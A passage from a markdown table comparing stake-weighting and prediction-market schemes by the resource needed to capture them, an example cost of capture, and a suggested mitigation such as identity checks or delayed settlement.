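| Proportional money stake | Over half the stake, if the rule uses a median | Cooperation among fewer than 1% of wallets in over half of Bittensor's subnets | Stake caps combined with identity checks |
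| Square-root money stake | Capital and many accounts | 100 tokens in 100 accounts for 100 votes | One account per person |
| Prediction market | Capital, or control over the outcome | About $16 on average for a four-point push in small markets | More traders, independent forecasts and delayed settlement |
| Personal stake | A believable claim to be affected | Little, if people only have to tick a box | Evidence of the claim |
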